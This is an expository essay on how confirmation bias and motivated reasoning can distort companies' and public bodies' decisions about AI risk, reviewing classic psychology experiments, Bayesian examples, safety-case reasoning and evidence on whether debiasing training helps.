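# Confirmation bias in organisations' AI risk decisions, and whether training reduces it

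## What confirmation bias is and where it can enter AI risk decisions

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. Francis Bacon described it in 1620, and psychologists have run experiments on it since around 1960. It is relevant to AI risk decisions, in which companies and public bodies judge, usually on incomplete evidence, whether an AI system is safe enough to train, release, use or leave running. The people who make these decisions tend to expect a particular answer before the evidence arrives, and many also prefer one. If the bias distorts their judgement, training might reduce it, and a regulator might require that training. However, nobody appears to have published a trial of such training on an AI developer's staff. Nearly all the evidence comes from students, risk analysts and other professionals, so how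 far it applies to AI risk decisions has to be judged case by case.

### Three routes

Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the experiments, uses the term for selectivity that the person does not notice. Someone with confirmation bias builds a one-sided case, as an attorney knowingly does for a client, but believes she is weighing the evidence fairly. Nickerson admits that deliberate and unnoticed selectivity are hard to tell apart in practice. His definition covers seeking and interpreting evidence. The glossary entry *Confirmation bias* from FORRT, a network that teaches open and reproducible research, adds recall and lists "myside bias" as a related term.

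Confirmation bias can first enter a risk decision during the search for evidence. People told to find out whether a stranger is an extrovert tend to ask questions to which an extrovert would answer yes. Introverts also answer yes to some of them, so the askers find support for whichever type they were told to look for. Similarly, an evaluator who expects that a model cannot write working attack code may try a few plain requests, get nothing useful and stop.

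Confirmation bias in interpretation means that people read the same evidence differently depending on what they already believe. In a 1983 experiment that Nickerson describes, Darley and Gross showed two groups the same videotape of a child taking a school test. The group that believed she came from a well-off home rated her above her grade level, and the group that believed she came from a poor home rated her below it. Similarly, when an AI model fails a task, an evaluator who expects the model to lack the ability takes the failure as evidence of that, while one who expects the model to be dangerous suspects a bad prompt.

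The last way confirmation bias can enter is through how people weigh and remember evidence. People who draw coloured beads from a bag to guess its contents can become more confident in their guess even when the colour they drew was equally likely under the rival guess. In research by Deanna Kuhn, participants remembered evidence as fitting their theories better than it had. A committee member who remembers four clean test reports but forgets the caveat in the fifth would be making a similar mistake.

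### Related biases

The concept closest to confirmation bias is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered towards a conclusion the person wants to be true. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) distinguishes an accuracy goal, the wish to be right, from a directional goal, the wish to reach a particular answer. A person can hold both strongly. An engineer whose bonus depends on the launch date, and who reads an ambiguous transcript as harmless, has put the directional goal first. Money is one possible motive. Hutmacher and colleagues think a threat to one's identity is probably more important, though they also cite evidence of the effect in abstract learning tasks unrelated to anyone's identity.

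People can show confirmation bias without wanting a particular answer. Nickerson considers both the motivated and unmotivated forms well documented. An outside contractor with no stake in a model can still test it only in ways her first guess suggests. The belief a person tries to confirm can also conflict with what they want, as when a manager believes a model is dangerous but hopes it is safe. Whether the bias is motivated matters for training. Perkins and colleagues found that people who had listed reasons only for their own side could give reasons for the other side when asked. Later writers took this to mean that the people lacked motivation, not ability. If so, teaching people how to argue the other side would add little, and the hard part would be getting them to do it unasked.

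The other related concepts are easier to distinguish from confirmation bias. Overconfidence is being surer than one's record warrants. An evaluator who is 99% confident in her verdicts but right only 85% of the time is overconfident, though she may not have favoured any hypothesis. Groupthink occurs when people keep quiet about their doubts to avoid conflict. Two members of a release committee might each have doubts about a model, assume the other has none, and say nothing, although both may have read the evidence fairly. Automation bias is relying too readily on an automated system's output, as when a reviewer accepts an automated grader's "safe" label without opening the transcript, perhaps against her own first impression. Bias blind spot is judging oneself less biased than other people. A head of safety with this bias might want outside auditors for a rival's tests but trust his own team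 to assess its own work, and he is also unlikely to sign up for training on bias.

### Who makes the decisions

Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, choose the tasks, prompts, tools and number of attempts, and decide when to stop. An evaluator who expects to find no dangerous abilities can stop after the first test that shows none, while one who expects to find some can keep testing until they do, and both can accurately report what they did.

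Their results may go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work through an example about cyberattacks in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Its top claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it: that the system would give attackers no extra help with conventional attacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. Further claims and evidence support those two. This is an "inability" argument. A safety case can also accept that the system could do harm, but argue that controls prevent it or that its developers can trust it not to.

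People who write a safety case of any kind argue for a conclusion, as the attorney does in Nickerson's contrast. This does no harm as long as everyone reads the document as advocacy, but it becomes harmful when the writers or senior managers come to see it as an impartial weighing of the evidence. Barrett and colleagues call AI developers' blind spots inevitable and want outsiders to look for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument.

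The decision-makers are executives or a release committee, and Barrett and colleagues expect that they may have limited technical background. They also point out that nobody has set a standard for how much assurance is enough. Such standards exist for car electronics and aircraft software, but developers of the most advanced AI have to decide for themselves. A committee can therefore hold welcome evidence to a lower standard than unwelcome evidence without noticing. Nickerson reports an argument by Pyszczynski and Greenberg that people generally need less evidence to accept a hypothesis than to reject it. A committee that announces a launch date has also taken a position, and Nickerson concludes from experiments that people who have treated evidence evenhandedly can become highly biased once they have done so.

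Confirmation bias can also affect the staff who oversee a system in use. If a monitoring tool has raised two hundred false alarms, the operator is right to expect the next one to be false. But if he therefore closes it unread, he won't find out if it was real. Similarly, a benefits office that investigates only the claimants its software flags will find some fraud among them but learn nothing about the other claimants.

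### When favouring one's own hypothesis is an error

The operator's case shows that leaning on a prior belief is often reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to see where reason stops. Write the belief as odds. Then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. A ratio near 1 means that the evidence hardly discriminates.

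Suppose, hypothetically, that a team thinks a new model is 20% likely to have a dangerous capability (odds of 1 to 4). The team runs a test and finds no sign of the capability. How much this result should lower the team's estimate depends on how often the test would find nothing even if the model had the capability.

| | Weak test | Strong test |
|---|---|---|
| No sign, if the model has the capability | 80% | 20% |
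| No sign, if the model lacks it | 98% | 95% |
| Likelihood ratio of "no sign" | 0.82 | 0.21 |
| Chance of the capability after "no sign" | 17% | 5% |
| Chance of the capability after a sign | 71% | 80% |
| How often the test shows no sign, overall | 94% | 80% |

With the weak test, capable models that show nothing account for 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of all cases, and incapable models that show nothing account for 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784. A model that shows nothing therefore has a 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.784) chance of being capable, or about 17%. The team started at 20%, so it has learned very little. The strong test would have lowered the estimate to 5%.

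The bias is to read a weak test's result as if it came from the strong test. Running the weak test is not itself biased. It may need few resources, and a team that reads the result correctly keeps its estimate at 17% and knows that it has more to do. But a team that hopes to pass has an obvious reason to misread it, since the weak test gives a clean result 94% of the time. Repeating the weak test helps less than one might think, because it would take about eight independent weak tests to equal one strong test. Eight tests that share a flaw, such as a prompt that never gets the best out of the model, provide closer to one test's worth of evidence.

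Nickerson describes a habit that leads to this mistake. People ask how well the evidence fits their hypothesis but not how well it fits the rival. "No sign" is 98% likely if the capability is absent, but it is also 80% likely if the capability is present, so it is only weak evidence of absence. Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom argued in 1983 that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias comes down to this omission. On that reading, much of the problem is that people lack a method they could learn.

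By contrast, two people who start from different priors make no error by ending up with different estimates. After a strong test finds no problem, someone who began at 50% should be at about 17%, and someone who began at 2% should be below half a percent, because both apply the same likelihood ratio. It would be an error to let that ratio depend on whether they like the result. A rough check is to ask whether the team would have thought the test a good one if it had come out the other way.

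Motives might also bias what people believe after they have worked out the probabilities correctly. In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) proposes a model of motivated reasoning with two unconscious stages. The mind first uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each hypothesis. It then adopts the hypothesis with the highest expected value, based on what the person would gain or lose by accepting it if it is true and if it is false. In his worked example, the evidence gives a hypothesis only a 20% chance. Accepting it is worth 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false, so its expected value is 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. The rival hypothesis has an expected value of 2, so the person believes the less likely one. A launch manager who has more to gain from believing "the model is safe" could make the same error even if every number in the risk table were correct, and lessons in probability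 would not fix it. Rigoli's model is theoretical, and he says the debate over how much motives contribute to belief is far from settled.

A committee may reasonably refuse to release a model that it estimates has a 5% chance of causing serious harm. The severity of the harm is a reason to refuse, but it doesn't change the estimate.

### Testing where one expects a yes

People mostly test a hypothesis by looking at cases where they expect it to hold. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this the positive test strategy and show that it is often a good way to find out that a hypothesis is wrong. Early researchers, most notably Peter Wason with his number-rule task, had interpreted this strategy as confirmation bias.

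Suppose a team wants to predict which kinds of request get past a chatbot's safeguards. There are 1,000 kinds, and 50 of them work. The team's rule also picks out 50, of which 30 work. If the team tries a request that the rule marks as dangerous (a positive test), the rule is wrong in 20 cases out of 50, or 40%. If it tries one that the rule marks as harmless (a negative test), the rule is wrong in 20 cases out of 950, or about 2%. A tester looking for errors in the rule should therefore run positive tests.

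The general relation, in Klayman and Ha's notation, is

z⁺ = 1 − p(t)/p(h) + z⁻ × (1 − p(h))/p(h).

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the chances that a positive and a negative test will contradict the rule, p(t) is the share of cases that have the property in question, and p(h) is the share that the rule picks out. If p(h) = p(t), the first two terms cancel and z⁺ is (1 − p(t))/p(t) times z⁻. If 5% of cases have the property, a positive test is therefore 19 times as likely as a negative test to contradict the rule. Klayman and Ha think that people mostly ask about rare things, such as diseases, and that their hypotheses mostly pick out about the right number of cases.

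The strategy fails when the team's rule is too narrow. If the team believes that requests framed as fiction get through, when in fact any request with an invented purpose does, every fictional request will succeed and the rule will appear correct. Wason designed his task so that the rule people were likely to guess first would be too narrow in the same way.

A further difficulty in safety work is that the two kinds of test expose different mistakes. Positive tests show where the team feared a danger that was not there, and negative tests show the dangers it missed, which are usually more serious. Klayman and Ha make the same point about a serious infectious disease, where they would look hard at the people who tested negative. But misses are rare. Only twenty of the 950 kinds of request get through, so thirty kinds picked at random would all come up clean about half the time. A team that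 words its hypothesis as "the model refuses what it should" will mostly test these 950 kinds, because it expects the model to refuse them, and most of its results will be clean.

Klayman and Ha's analysis also includes a better way to find the rule's misses, which is to check the rule against known cases of what it is meant to catch. The rule misses 20 of the 50 kinds of request that work, so each known break-in has a 40% chance of revealing a miss, compared with 2% for a blind search. However, a developer may know of few break-ins before release.

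### Whether the bias serves a purpose

If positive testing is often sensible, confirmation bias as a whole may be too. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017) that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' arguments. On this account, when people on each side argue only their own case, the group hears both without anyone having to prepare two. The bias need not involve a wish to believe anything, and Rigoli counts Mercier and Sperber among the sceptics about motivated belief.

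There are two objections to Mercier and Sperber's view that confirmation bias is useful in argument. The first is that an arguer who never thinks of the objections to her view will be bad at meeting them. The second is that people also show the bias when they are alone, on puzzles in which they have no stake and no opponent. Mercier and Sperber can reply that a habit formed in argument carries over to solitary thought. Even so, the benefit depends on somebody in the room who disagrees and has the standing to say so, and a release committee whose members all want the launch has no such person.

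Uwe Peters, in *What Is the Function of Confirmation Bias?* (2020), proposes a different purpose. People who hold on to a belief about others can bring them to match it. Experiments that Nickerson reviews support this mechanism. Men who believed that the woman on the telephone was attractive behaved differently towards her and drew more appealing responses from her, and studies of teachers' expectations of their pupils found something similar. So a director who keeps believing that her safety team is careful may end up with a more careful team. But a committee's beliefs about a finished AI model do not change whether it can help with an attack. A bias can also serve an evolutionary purpose without making beliefs accurate. Rigoli describes his model as compatible with accounts in which motivated reasoning grows out of self-deception, which might benefit the deceiver even though the belief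 is false.

### Whether small biases add up

Seth Herd, in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, argues that experiments understate confirmation bias. Herd studied cognitive biases for a US intelligence research programme from 2011 to 2014 and moved to AI alignment in 2022. The bias measured in the laboratory tends to be modest at any single stage of reasoning, but a view about AI risk forms over several stages, each of which feeds the next: framing the question, selecting evidence, evaluating it and remembering it. Herd counts these four stages twice, once for a person's own biases and once for biases adopted from people they trust. He gives each stage a Bayes factor, the number by which it multiplies the odds in favour of the person's existing view, and multiplies the factors together.

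| Stage (own bias / bias from trusted others) | Very careful debiaser | Careful about selecting evidence | Typical thinker | Motivated, in an echo chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 1.05 / 1.05 | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.5 / 1.5 |
| Selecting evidence | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.9 / 2 | 2.5 / 4 |
| Evaluating evidence | 1.06 / 1.06 | 1.12 / 1.12 | 1.12 / 1.12 | 1.4 / 1.4 |
| Remembering evidence | 1.02 / 1.02 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.1 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 1.2 |
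| Product | 1.55 | 2.86 | 9.01 | 63.5 |
| After a discount for biases that do not align | 1.39 | 2.30 | 6.60 | 44.7 |
| A belief that deserves 50% becomes | 58% | 69% | 86% | 97% |

Herd's figure of 1.9 for selection comes from a meta-analysis of how people choose what to read, and the 1.12 and 1.1 are his rough estimates from studies on evaluation and memory. He calls the framing figures a "pure wild guess". He found little evidence on the social half and assumed it is about as large as the individual half. He also guessed the discount. If we use only the three figures based on published studies, the typical thinker's factor is 1.9 × 1.12 × 1.1 = 2.34, and 50% becomes 70%, which is still a sizeable error but well short of 86%.

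Even the three figures are unreliable as Bayes factors. Someone who rates a congenial study 12% higher on a quality scale has not necessarily given it 1.12 times the weight in her conclusion, and someone who reads twice as many articles on her own side may know it and allow for it. On the other hand, Herd applies the bias only once per stage. If it applied to each item of evidence, the total would be larger, and ten items at 1.12 each would give a factor of about 3.1. It is also unclear what the underlying studies measured. Herd cites a proof by Little (2025) that when researchers know only a proxy for people's motives, such as their party, and not their prior beliefs, they cannot distinguish motivated reasoning from unbiased reasoning with different priors. A few newer experiments do separate the two, and Herd concludes from them that motives explain a good part of the effect but not all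 of it. The claim that biases compound when they point the same way seems sound, but the size of the combined effect is unknown.

The argument favours neither side of the debate about AI. The motives Herd mentions include the wish for a bright future, pride in facing doom squarely, and loyalty to a group or a theory. In the team that should be at 17% after its weak test, his factor of 2.30 would put a member who was already sure that the model is harmless at 8% and one who was already sure that it is dangerous at 32%, although both have seen the same result. This doesn't mean that the truth lies halfway between them or that everyone should be less sure. Two commenters on Herd's essay had found that they were underconfident, one from a calibration quiz and the other from months of forecasting, though Herd suspects that such people are few. The motives may also be less balanced inside a company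 than in the wider debate, since a launch usually brings in money and a delay usually costs money.

Herd illustrates framing with two well-known estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur, multiplied their probabilities and got about 5%, which he later raised to 10%. Nate Soares listed the conditions that must all hold to avoid one, thought each was unlikely, and put the risk above 90%. Herd thinks the framings are linked to the conclusions. They may well be, but the expected conclusion could have influenced the choice of framing, because someone who already expects disaster will naturally ask what it would take to avoid it.

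Compounding is easier to see in a safety case, because the steps are written down. Barrett and colleagues took a seven-component fragment of their cyber case and calculated that being 95% sure of the whole requires being 99.3% sure of each component, if the components are independent and all of them must hold. Suppose the people writing such a case lean slightly towards their own conclusion and put 99.3% for each component where 97% would be fair. Few reviewers would object to any one of those figures. But seven components at 97% give about 81% for the whole, so the committee would read that the claim has a one in twenty chance of failing when the chance is nearly one in five.

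## Experiments on how people test beliefs and judge evidence about AI

Psychologists have mostly studied confirmation bias with small puzzles unrelated to AI. The puzzles are still relevant because designers of debiasing training reuse them. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes a video game that uses three of them (a card task, a cause-finding task and an interview task) to draw players into the bias, then explains what they should have done. Players who later do better on similar problems may have become less biased, or they may just have learned the puzzles. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what each puzzle measures.

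### Guessing a rule

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the students wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was that the three numbers increase. Six students got it right at the first attempt, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced any. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up by two.

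The six successful students tried eight sets on average before their announcement, while the 22 unsuccessful students tried fewer than four. Wason also checked whether each set fitted or conflicted with the reasons the student had given so far. The ratio of conflicting to fitting sets averaged 1.79 among the successful students and 0.24 among the unsuccessful ones, 15 of whom tried no conflicting set.

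A "no" doesn't expose a wrong rule if that rule predicted the "no". A student who believes that the numbers go up by two might try 6, 4, 2 and hear that the set doesn't fit, just as her rule predicted. To discover her mistake, she needs a set that her rule excludes but the true rule allows, such as 1, 2, 50. In Klayman and Ha's analysis, positive tests cannot reveal the error when the guess is too narrow, as hers is.

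Students often stayed close to their first idea even after Wason told them it was wrong. In just over half of the cases, the next set of numbers they tried still fitted the rejected rule. One student announced that the middle number is the mean of the outer two. The student then tried 6, 10, 14, then 7, 11, 15, then 2, 25, 48, and announced that the difference between the first two numbers, added to the second, gives the third, which is the same rule in different words. A safety team whose claim fails a review could make the same mistake by rewording the claim and taking it for a new one.

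People may test a hypothesis better when someone else supplies it. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989) compared the number-rule task with a task in which undergraduates only had to assess hypotheses. The students consistently looked for disconfirming evidence when they only assessed hypotheses, but used a different strategy when they also had to come up with them. If the same holds for AI evaluators, an outsider who is given a developer's claim might test it harder than the person who thought of it. Undergraduates solving number puzzles are very different from AI evaluators, but the idea fits Barrett and colleagues' case for bringing in outsiders to look for defeaters.

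### Choosing which cards to turn

Wason published his card task in 1968, and Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017), in *The Wason Selection Task*, pooled 228 of the experiments psychologists have since run with it. In the original version, participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, another letter (say K), 3 and 7. The rule to check is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants must pick only the cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four.

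- The D might have a number other than 3 on its back, which would break the rule, so it needs turning.
- The K doesn't matter, because the rule makes no claim about cards with a K.
- The 3 doesn't matter either. If it has a D on its back it fits the rule, and if it has another letter the rule doesn't apply to it.
- The 7 might have a D on its back, which would break the rule, so it needs turning.

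The answer is therefore D and 7. Most people choose D alone, or D and 3. The table gives pooled results for abstract rules like this one, for rules about everyday matters such as how people travel to a place, and for rules about what people may or must do. Its column headings use the letters and numbers of the abstract version.

| Kind of rule | Experiments | D only | D and 3 | D, 3 and 7 | D and 7 (correct) |
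|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 104 | 36% | 39% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday | 44 | 23% | 37% | 11% | 29% |
| Permission or duty | 80 | 13% | 19% | 4% | 64% |

The percentages cover only people who made one of these four choices, because many experimenters reported no others. The share of all participants who get the abstract version right is lower. In one experiment with 351 participants, about 20 gave the correct answer, D and 7. They were 9% of the people who made one of the four choices and 6% of all participants.

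The safety rule "if a request is dangerous, the model refuses it" has the same form. Someone checking this rule against a chatbot's logs should look at how the model responded to dangerous requests and at what users had asked for when it complied. Reading the refusals corresponds to turning over the 3. The many dangerous requests found there will seem to support the rule, but no refusal can show that it is false.

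In the experiments in the bottom row of the table, participants looked for people who might be breaking a rule, such as "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". Nearly two thirds of their choices were correct, although the logic is the same as in the other tasks. A manager might therefore get better checks from a reviewer by asking "where does the model break this rule?" than by asking "does the rule hold?". However, some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the rule. Ragni and colleagues note that some rules of this kind, such as one about postage on letters, helped only people who already knew them, and few reviewers have long experience of rules for AI models.

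Choosing D and 3 may also be reasonable. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that people pick the cards from which they expect to learn most, given how common the letters and numbers are. Suppose 5% of the cards in a large pack have a D and 10% have a 3. If the rule holds for the pack, half of the 3s have a D on the back. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only 5% of them do. Finding a D behind the 3 would therefore favour the rule by ten to one. Turning the 7 would nearly always reveal some other letter. That result is certain if the rule holds and 95% likely if letters and numbers are unrelated, so it would favour the rule by only about 1.05 to one. Turning the 3 is therefore a sensible way to learn about the pack, but the instructions ask about the four cards on the table, and for those only D and 7 matter. Ragni and colleagues set Oaksford and Chater's theory aside because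 it doesn't predict how often people make each choice.

In the theory that fitted their data best, which goes back to Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason in 1970, people start with the cards that the rule mentions. Some go on to consider all four, and only those who fully understand that they should look for cards that could break the rule choose just D and 7. On this account people overlook the 7, and no wish or prior belief is involved, since nobody arrives at the experiment believing that Ds go with 3s. So the task measures a weakness in testing that could contribute to confirmation bias, but not how strongly people favour their own beliefs. That makes it a rather easy test for training to pass, because the video game teaches players to look for cases of "P and not Q", which they can learn to do without becoming any fairer to evidence they dislike.

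### Finding a cause and interviewing a stranger

In the cause-finding task, people do prefer one outcome. Tschirgi (1980), in *Sensible Reasoning*, gave adults and children from three school grades eight everyday stories, each with a good or a bad outcome. Lapidow and Walker (2022), in *Clarifying the Causal Logic of a Classic Control of Variables Task*, describe one in which a cake made with honey, wheat flour and butterfat turns out well. The hypothesis is that the honey was responsible and the other two ingredients made no difference. Participants choose whether to test this by replacing the honey with sugar and keeping everything else, or by keeping the honey and replacing the flour and the fat.

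Tschirgi counted only replacing the honey as a proper test. Both children and adults chose that test when the cake had turned out badly, but preferred to keep the honey when it had turned out well. They seem to have been trying to get another good cake. A development team can face a similar choice. Suppose it adds three safeguards at once, attacks on the model stop working, and the team credits one of the three, a new filter. To check whether the filter is responsible, the team should remove it and attack the model again with the other two safeguards in place. A team that is pleased with the result will be reluctant to do that, even in a test environment where nobody could be harmed, and may release the model without knowing whether the filter has any effect.

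Lapidow and Walker think the task is unfair to the participants. The hypothesis is that the honey mattered and that the flour and the fat did not. Replacing the honey tests the first part, and replacing the flour and the fat tests the second, so both options are valid. If the cake made with sugar is also good, the sugar may have done what the honey did, and participants have to assume that it didn't.

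Lapidow and Walker therefore built a version without these ambiguities. Participants saw a toy that plays music if at least one of the three blocks on it is of a special type. They then had to test a claim about which of three new blocks was special. In each of two questions, one option replaced some of these blocks with blocks known to do nothing, which made the test informative. The other option replaced the same blocks with special ones, which guaranteed music but made the test useless. A significant majority of the adults, and of the seven- and nine-year-olds tested so far, chose the informative options. So people can pass up a pleasant result to learn something, at least when the alternative teaches them nothing. But participants never had to choose between removing the suspected cause and keeping it, so the experiment doesn't show whether people who like a result avoid the one test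 that could make them lose it.

This matters for training because the video game teaches that removing the honey is the right answer. A player who keeps it may be told she was biased, although she chose a reasonable test of half the hypothesis.

In the interview task mentioned earlier, people question a stranger about his or her personality. Snyder and Swann (1978), in *Hypothesis-Testing Processes in Social Interaction*, gave 58 women at the University of Minnesota a description of an extravert or an introvert and asked them to find out whether a stranger matched it. Each woman chose 12 questions from a list of 26. Student judges had classed 11 as questions one would ask a known extravert, such as what the person would do to liven things up at a party, ten as questions for a known introvert, such as what the person dislikes about loud parties, and five as neutral. Women checking for an extravert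 chose more extravert questions, and those checking for an introvert chose more introvert questions.

Some of the women had heard that a personality test supported the description, and others had no reason to believe it, but both groups asked noticeably similar questions. An evaluator could therefore lean towards a hypothesis merely because it was in the assignment. Someone told to establish whether a model is safe might plan different tests from someone told to establish whether it is dangerous, even if neither has an opinion about the model.

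In a second experiment, 20 students interviewed strangers to see whether they were extraverts, and another 20 did so to see whether they were introverts. Twelve judges then heard recordings of the strangers' answers, without the questions and without knowing what the interviewers were looking for. To the judges, the strangers seemed more like the type their interviewer had been checking for. Someone asked how they would liven up a party will talk about doing that, and so sound more extraverted. Evaluators who question a chatbot about its intentions run a similar risk, since the chatbot may well go along with a leading question, and a colleague who reads only the answers can't correct for the question's influence.

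The list of questions exaggerates the effect, though. Only five questions were neutral, so everyone had to choose at least seven that presupposed the person was an extravert or an introvert. Participants could not write a neutral question of their own, such as how often the person goes to parties. The experiment shows which way people lean when most of the available questions are leading, but not how often they would write leading questions themselves. The game's advice is to include some introvert questions when testing whether someone is an extravert. That helps to balance the interview, but a question that extraverts and introverts would answer differently would be better still.

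### Reading mixed evidence, alone and in groups

The best-known experiment on how people judge evidence is in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They recruited 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. The experimenters swapped the studies' methods between students, so that a method that supported deterrence for some students counted against it for others. Both sides rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing. Many also said that reading the two studies had made them more sure of their original view.

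The lopsided ratings can be reasonable. Someone with good grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect a flaw in a study that contradicts it, just as a physicist suspects the equipment when a measurement seems to break a well-established law. But the students discounted the study that conflicted with their view, counted the agreeing study at full value, and concluded that the pair supported them more strongly than before. This is an error because it uses the prior belief twice, once to grade the evidence and once as the starting point to which the evidence is added.

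The claim that mixed evidence makes people's existing views more extreme has not held up well. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) reports three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, that randomly assigned the evidence each person saw. People generally moved towards the evidence they read, even if they had started on the other side. Lord and colleagues, by contrast, had shown everyone the same mixed evidence and relied largely on the students' own reports of how their views had changed. A safety committee that reads a worrying test report will therefore probably become somewhat more worried. The more likely failure is that it won't become worried enough, because it examines the unwelcome report much more critically than a welcome one.

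Committees also decide what further evidence to ask for. In *Biased Information Search in Group Decision Making*, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2000) asked groups of managers to make an investment decision. After reaching a preliminary decision, the groups could request articles by experts, knowing which side each article took. Groups whose members had all favoured the same option from the start requested more articles supporting it than opposing it. Groups in which some members had really preferred the other option searched more evenly.

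Of all the classic experiments, this one most closely resembles a release committee, because professionals met as a group, made a provisional decision and then chose what to read next. The result fits Mercier and Sperber's view that one-sided reasoning does less harm when people who disagree are present. A release committee whose members already agree would resemble the groups that searched worst.

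### Reading performance figures for AI

Unlike these experiments, *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) used evidence about AI. It reports two preregistered studies of German adults from an online panel. The first, with 1,692 people, was about parking permits. The second, with 2,464, was about self-driving cars and about predicting whether prisoners will reoffend. Hemesath and Tepe had to drop another part, on AI that detects tumours, because of a setup mistake.

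Each person first answered questions about AI, including a standard set on positive and negative attitudes, and then read a small table from a supposed evaluation. One version of the parking table looked like this:

| Who processes the applications | Satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised clerks | 348 | 98 |
| Artificial intelligence | 202 | 41 |

Participants had to say whether people rated the clerks or the AI better. The clerks satisfied 348 out of 446 applicants, or 78%, and the AI satisfied 202 out of 243, or 83%, so the correct answer was the AI, even though the clerks satisfied more people in total. Another version swapped the numbers, which made the clerks the correct answer. Two control versions used the same numbers but compared "Municipality A" with "Municipality B", so that attitudes to AI could not affect the answer. The tables for cars and prisoners worked in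 the same way. In the car table, one type of vehicle completed 75% of its test drives without a dangerous fault and the other completed 84%.

The question about parking permits only required comparing two fractions. People whose attitudes strongly favoured the correct answer were about 20 percentage points more likely to give it than people in the control group, and people whose attitudes strongly opposed it were more than 20 points less likely to. The effect was similarly strong for self-driving cars. On predicting reoffending, opposed attitudes lowered accuracy by a similar amount, but favourable attitudes didn't significantly raise it. Attitudes to AI made no difference in the control groups, so the effect can't be explained by people with certain attitudes being worse at arithmetic.

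Political views about AI mattered less. Hemesath and Tepe also asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. Opinions on this had a clear effect only in the prisoner case, where people were up to 15 points less likely to give a correct answer that went against their opinion. That result depends on a single survey question, because answers to the regulation questions were not consistent enough to combine. The effect was larger when the researchers used another of the regulation questions.

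It's less clear what the effect consists of. In the parking study, people answered correctly only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. In the other study, they were correct 66% of the time for cars and 61% for prisoners. Many people evidently couldn't work out the answer or didn't try, and people who have to guess may well follow their existing attitudes. That is different from misreading figures they understood. Both could lead to a bad decision, but clearer figures would help mainly with the guessing. A table of percentages would leave much less to guess about, and test reports on AI models usually give percentages.

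A prior belief might also have affected the answers legitimately. The questions about cars and prisoners asked which option people thought was more reliable. In the prisoner table, which used the same numbers as the parking table, a difference as large as the one between 78% and 83% would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally good. A statistically careful person who had good reasons to trust psychiatrists more than software could still trust the psychiatrists after seeing that table. The control groups don't rule this out, since nobody has a prior belief about "Procedure A". But this explanation works less well for parking permits, where the effect was just as strong, because the possible answers were about which service people had rated better, and people could only learn that from the table.

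Hemesath and Tepe call their finding motivated reasoning, but their attitude scale mixes feelings about AI, such as excitement or finding it sinister, with beliefs about it, such as that it makes errors. The results therefore show that people read figures in line with what they already think or feel about AI, which fits the definition of confirmation bias, but not that they did so because they wanted something to be true. The results also don't show whether enthusiasts or sceptics are more biased, because the main analysis pools tables in which the AI did better with tables in which the humans did. This second gap matters more to a developer, because its staff are probably keener on AI than the average German.

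### Overseeing advice from AI

An official or a doctor using an AI system usually sees its advice on one case at a time, without a table of its past performance. She may rely on the advice too readily, which is called automation bias, or she may follow it mainly when it agrees with what she already thinks. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, called the second pattern selective adherence and tested for both in the Netherlands. Participants were given a prediction about several teachers, from either an algorithm or a human expert, and had to decide which teacher's contract a school should not renew.

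In the first study, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm's advice than the expert's. The second, with 904 participants, found the same, but people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third study repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this stereotype effect. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused many families of benefit fraud, a large share of them from minorities. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination.

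If they are right, awareness can suppress the bias, at least for a time and for widely discussed kinds of error, which would be encouraging for training. But the civil servants differed from the earlier participants in their work as well as in the news they had recently read, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. They may also have been careful about ethnicity in particular. Someone who has learned to distrust advice against minority teachers might still follow advice that supports her opinion of a colleague.

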